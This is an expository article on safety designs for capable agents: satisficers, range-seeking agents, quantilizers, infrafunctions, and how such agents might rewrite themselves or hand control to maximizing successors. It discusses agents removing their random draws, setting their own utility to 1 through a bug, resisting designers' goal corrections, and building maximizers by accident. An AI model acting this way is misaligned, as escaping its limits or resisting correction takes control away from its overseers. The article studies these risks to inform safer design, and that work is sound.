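Setting a threshold for each of several values doesn't help either. If any plan reaches all the thresholds, an agent that maximizes the smallest margin above any threshold will find one, so the satisficer can accept that maximizer as a successor. One commenter thought many thresholds would offer some protection, because an agent that must secure hundreds of things people care about has less room to ruin the rest. That would make the maximizer less dangerous, but the satisficer would be just as willing to build it.

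### Agents that aim for a range

A satisficer sets no upper limit on the expected utility it accepts, so it finds whatever a maximizer does acceptable. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong considers agents that maximize f(E[U]), where f first rises and then falls. Such an agent wants its expected utility to be high enough but not too high.

In his example, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One action, picked at random, will become unavailable, and the agent will choose between the other two. A maximizer of any utility function would rank the three actions and take the higher-ranked of the two that remain. The six strict rankings give expected utilities of 1.7, 3.3, 6.7 or 8.3, all outside the range. The agent can get an expected utility of 5 by choosing at random, or by following circular preferences that take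 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0. So it has no reason to become a maximizer of any utility function over these actions.

Such an agent may still rewrite itself into something else. Suppose its three actions are worth 0, 4 and 11. If the action worth 11 becomes unavailable, no choice between the other two gives an expected utility above 4. Before it knows which action will become unavailable, the agent therefore wants to commit to a policy whose average utility over all three cases is in the range. Armstrong said in reply to a comment that the design is highly unstable and will usually turn itself into something else very quickly.

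*Not all non maximisers become maximisers* discusses a similar agent, which Armstrong calls a doubly bounded satisficer. If this agent knows exactly what each plan will yield, it can turn itself into a maximizer with a new utility function that is 1 when U is in the range and 0 otherwise. Its behavior is stranger when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose it will choose between two options with values drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. If the range is narrowly around 1/2, it can choose at random. If the range is narrowly around 2/3, it has to maximize, because the larger of the two values averages 2/3. If it takes the larger value when both are above 1/2 and chooses at random otherwise, its average is 25/48 (the post gives 19/48 because of an arithmetic error), and no natural utility function leads to that policy.

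These agents also have reasons to stay ignorant. Suppose an agent wants its confidence in some claim to be between 40% and 60%, and a video tape would settle the matter. If its confidence is 50%, it does best not to watch. If its confidence is 30%, it might have an unreliable witness watch the tape, since a vague report could move its confidence into the range.

The more serious fault for a designer is that keeping expected utility in the right range does little to constrain what the agent does. Armstrong notes that the agent can mix an extreme plan with a useless one. If taking over a factory district yields 1,000 and doing nothing yields 0, an agent that wants an expected utility between 4 and 6 can take over the district with probability 0.5% and otherwise do nothing. Over 100 such choices, it has a 39% chance of taking over the district at least once. The upper limit keeps the agent from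 becoming a maximizer of U, but it doesn't rule out any particular plan.

### Which goals survive rewriting

An agent that can rewrite itself could change its goal as well as its way of choosing. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when it would. In the first version of its model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the policy it installs for the next step. In the second version, the agent installs a utility function instead, and that determines its next policy.

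Their example is a system that plays chess through a text interface for a reward. A bug lets it type a command that sets its own utility function to 1 in all circumstances. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future. An agent that judges future events by whatever utility function it will have at the time should type the command, because it will then rate everything that happens as perfect. Everitt and colleagues call such agents hedonistic. An agent that judges the future by its present utility function but ignores the effect of rewriting on its later choices is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident. An agent that uses its present utility function and also predicts its later choices correctly values an action by

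E[u + γ · V(π′)],

where u is the utility of the next step, γ discounts later utility, and V(π′) is the later utility if the new policy π′ makes the choices. The present utility function supplies both u and V. This agent would realize that its future self would no longer care about winning at chess, and so it would leave the command alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every policy it later installs will also choose optimally. If π′ chose worse after some observation that the agent considers possible, V(π′) would be lower, and installing π′ would not be optimal. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code.

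That result protects the utility function, but it doesn't protect mildness. Everitt and colleagues mention that designers sometimes make agents explore at random, and that since this usually lowers expected utility, the agents may rewrite themselves to stop. The same applies to a quantilizer that judges its future by the scores. In the 1,000-plan example, with q = 0.01, it draws from ten plans whose scores average about 6.4, while the top plan scores 30. By that standard, removing the random draw is an improvement of almost 24. (They also note that an agent of this kind will resist designers who want to correct its goal.)

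### Goals that call for a random draw

The previous argument assumes that the agent judges its successors by a single utility function, under which a random mixture of options is never better than the best option in it. For years this seemed to mean that every safety method relying on random choice would fail, because a capable enough agent would find the random step and remove it.

An agent whose goal is an infrafunction instead judges each option by whichever utility function in a set rates it lowest. In the 1,000-plan example, the set that leads to quantilizing guarantees the agent about 0.5 if it keeps its random draw. If it rewrote itself to always take the best ordinary plan, its worst case would be a loss of nearly 100. So it has a strong reason to keep the draw, and greater intelligence wouldn't change the comparison. According to the original work on infrafunctions, such an agent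 never wants to remove its randomness, however capable it becomes.

The claim needs a further step, because the agent learns things as it goes, and worst-case agents tend to abandon their plans when news arrives. The remedy is a rule for revising the set. Suppose the agent has seen a history h, which had probability P(h) given its policy. For each utility function V in the set, and for each policy it might follow from here, it adds up

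P(h) · (expected V after h) + (expected V over all the histories that didn't happen, weighted by their probabilities),

and it picks the policy with the highest minimum over the set. This sum is just the value of the agent's complete policy as calculated at the start. So the agent never sees a reason after h to depart from what it wanted at the start, and a successor with any other goal would do no better by the original standard. A utility function that is already doing well in the histories that didn't happen has a large second term. It is then unlikely to be the minimum, and the agent can concentrate on the others.

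In the weather example, an agent that became pessimistic again on every wet or dry day moved from q = 0.25 to q = 0.4. Under this revision rule, the agent on a wet day remembers that it would have used 0.25 on a dry one. If it switched to 0.4, the worst case would put all the hidden cost on dry days, and its guarantee across both kinds of day would fall from 0.50 to 0.39. If it switched to 0.2, the worst case would put the cost on wet days and the guarantee would fall to 0.44, so it stays at 0.25.

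The drawback is that the agent has to keep track of situations that never arose and know how probable they were. In Siniscalchi's terms, it gives up consequentialism, because its choice on a wet day depends on what it would have done on a dry one. After 30 yes-or-no observations, the agent could have had any of about a billion histories, and the second term depends on all the ones it didn't have. A real system would have to approximate that term.

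Standards other than worst-case reasoning can also lead an agent to keep randomizing. An agent might judge each choice by the geometric mean of its expected utilities under several utility functions, an idea from bargaining theory. Suppose two utility functions each give 1 to a different option and 0 to the other. Either option alone has a geometric mean of 0, while a coin toss between them has √(0.5 · 0.5) = 0.5, so the agent keeps the coin toss. It does so to compromise between two goals rather than to guard against an adversary. But a geometric mean needs weights for the candidate functions, and the quantilizer's designer chose quantilization because nobody could supply them.

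### What the bound already assumes

One critic replied that a plain quantilizer is just as stable if the bound on hidden cost is true. Suppose the quantilizer draws one complete policy at the start and follows it. If some policy builds a harmful successor with a hidden cost of 10,000, and the average hidden cost under the base distribution is at most 0.1, then the base probability of that policy is at most 1 in 100,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws it with probability at most 1 in 10,000. The critic concluded that most of the difficulty of reflective stability lies in the bound, which the infrafunction approach takes as given.

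The critic is right about safety. An infrafunction agent that wrongly believes the average hidden harm is at most 0.1 will always prefer its random draw to maximizing, but it will still build the dangerous successor too often. If the base distribution actually gives building the successor a probability of 1 in 1,000, the average hidden harm is at least 10. An agent with q = 0.25 then builds the successor 0.4% of the time if that policy scores well, for an expected harm of 40.

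The critic uses "stability" to mean how rarely the agent will escape its limits through the plans it draws, while in the original work it means that the agent has no reason to remove those limits. A quantilizer that ranks plans by score and follows its program has no standard that would justify drawing one at random. That may do no harm while it can only execute the plans it draws, but it would matter in a system that reasons about its own design, to which removing the random draw would look like an obvious repair.

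According to the critic, the hard part is finding a base distribution for which a tight bound holds. Simple distributions over policies don't separate policies that create optimizers from policies that don't, so the best-scoring policies mostly create an optimizer. The critic suggested drawing simple, conservative boundaries around familiar situations and behavior, and letting the worst case become much worse outside them. People could teach an agent such boundaries with relatively few examples. The agent could conveniently store them as an infrafunction and use it to work out, as it goes, that building a certain successor would lead to an unfamiliar situation. The critic thought one drawback was unavoidable. If the agent's caution covers everything that happens in the world, and not only its own behavior, the agent has a reason to stop people from doing unfamiliar things too.

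### Handing over by accident

A quantilizer can put a maximizer in charge without wanting to become one, because building and hiring optimizers is something people do. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 under the base distribution hands the task to a maximizer, and such plans score in the top tenth. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses one of them 1% of the time. Over 100 independent decisions, the chance that it does so at least once is

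1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

People following the base distribution would hand control to a maximizer at least once in 100 decisions about 10% of the time. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses such a plan in one decision out of ten, so over 100 decisions a handover is almost certain. These risks don't average out, because after the first handover the maximizer makes the decisions and the quantilizer's limit no longer applies.

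The cut-off can make this worse. Within the top fraction, a quantilizer doesn't favor maximizers, since it draws each plan in proportion to its base probability. But suppose people who delegate a task write two kinds of program equally often, one that stops when the result is good enough and one that pushes the score as far as it can. If only the second kind scores in the top tenth, the quantilizer will never write the first. A base distribution that accurately copies people would give no probability to rewriting one's own random draws, because people don't do that, but it would give some to writing a separate program to do a job, which is ordinary behavior.

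A designer could try to forbid such plans. In the discussion of the 2011 post, Armstrong called it very tricky to code a rule against unleashing or becoming a maximizer or something similar. A machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself would be extremely dangerous even if it didn't maximize anything. The designer could instead penalize plans that would give the agent much more power than a quantilizer would normally have, but this requires a reliable measure of power. Screening the base distribution could also make handovers rarer. If they make up 1 plan in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one handover in 100 decisions with q = 0.1 falls from 63% to 1%.

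### Ten steps in a row

The calculation for handovers assumed that a single decision is enough, but building a capable successor would more likely take many fairly ordinary steps. As with the earlier three-step disaster, a quantilizer that chooses each step separately gives much weaker protection, because the factor of 1/q applies again at every step. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, a sequence can become 10^10 times as probable.

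Suppose people take each of ten steps 10% of the time, so that they complete the sequence one time in ten billion. If each step is the best-scoring tenth of what people do at that point, a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth at every step always completes the sequence. Each step is something people regularly do, but the agent as a whole behaves like a maximizer.

To keep the total factor at 10 over ten steps, the designer would have to set q at 0.1^(1/10), or about 0.79, for each step. The agent would avoid only the worst fifth of its options each time. Suppose the value of a plan is the sum of ten independent steps, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Quantilizing every step at 0.79 gives a total of about 3.6 on average. Quantilizing once over complete plans at q = 0.1 gives a higher average, about 5.5, with the same total factor of 10.

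Carey's analysis treats tasks with many steps in this way, by counting a complete policy as one option. Although there are vastly more policies than actions, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows that an algorithm can compute the best quantilizing policy in polynomial time for a Markov decision process with finitely many states, where what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The problem therefore isn't qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization. In this setting, the unknown cost is an unknown penalty added to the reward. As with ordinary optimal policies, the agent never needs to remember how it reached its present state. If it discounts later rewards at a constant rate, it can also use the same rule at every step. The result extends earlier work on repeated games, which assumed that the costs of separate decisions were independent.

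For a general-purpose agent, the list of states would have to cover everything in the world that matters to the plan, and it would be so long that even a polynomial-time algorithm would be impractical. Choosing whole policies also doesn't help with the single-step handovers. Under the base distribution, about 10% of all sequences of 100 decisions contain a handover. If those sequences score best, they fill 95% of the top tenth, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that draws one complete sequence hands over 95% of the time, compared with 63% when it decides each step separately. To keep that probability to 1%, at most 1 in 1,000 sequences under the base distribution could contain a handover. Whole-policy quantilizing is a good defense against plans made of many unusual steps, but it can't correct a base distribution in which people often take the dangerous step themselves.

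### A little more optimization

Even if an agent never tries to escape its limit, its operators can change that limit. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the trade-off for a quantilizer built on a language model that imitates people. If the operators sample the model once, they get what a random good person would do, which is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. They can get better results by sampling many times and keeping the best output, or by telling the model to write as an unusually capable person, but either method also raises the odds of a bad outcome.

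A commenter on the proposal to let measured reliability set q worried that a little more optimization would always be tempting, because each increase does little extra damage, and that people might not notice they had gone too far until after the harm. The table shows how this could happen in the 1,000-plan example if the exotic plan loses 100 and the operators keep halving q.

| q | Average value of the ordinary plans drawn | Chance of drawing the exotic plan | Average result overall |
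|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.4% | 0.5 |
| 0.125 | 1.2 | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| 0.063 | 1.4 | 1.6% | −0.2 |
| 0.031 | 1.6 | 3.2% | −1.7 |

The operators see the second column improve every time, but they learn about the third only when the disaster happens. If they use the system 20 times at each of the first three settings, there is a 57% chance that they never see the exotic plan. They would then have 60 good results in support of halving q again, even though the true average result is already negative by that point.

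They can also increase the optimization pressure without changing q. If an operator runs a quantilizer with q = 0.1 ten times and keeps the highest-scoring plan, each run obeys the limit, but the operator's selection can make a plan up to 100 times as probable as under the base distribution. The exotic plan, which always has the highest score, is then chosen almost 10% of the time, instead of 1% with a single run.

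The proposal acknowledges that the temptation is real and sees a slight advantage in having theory set q instead of a person choosing it by hand. An operator who wants a smaller q would have to show that the proxy has become more reliable, for example with better results on held-out examples, which makes careless changes harder. But someone also chooses the examples, the margin for sampling error and the base distribution, and could adjust any of these under pressure to get more from the system. Available bounds are often very loose, so operators would have good reason to complain that the theoretical q is far too cautious.
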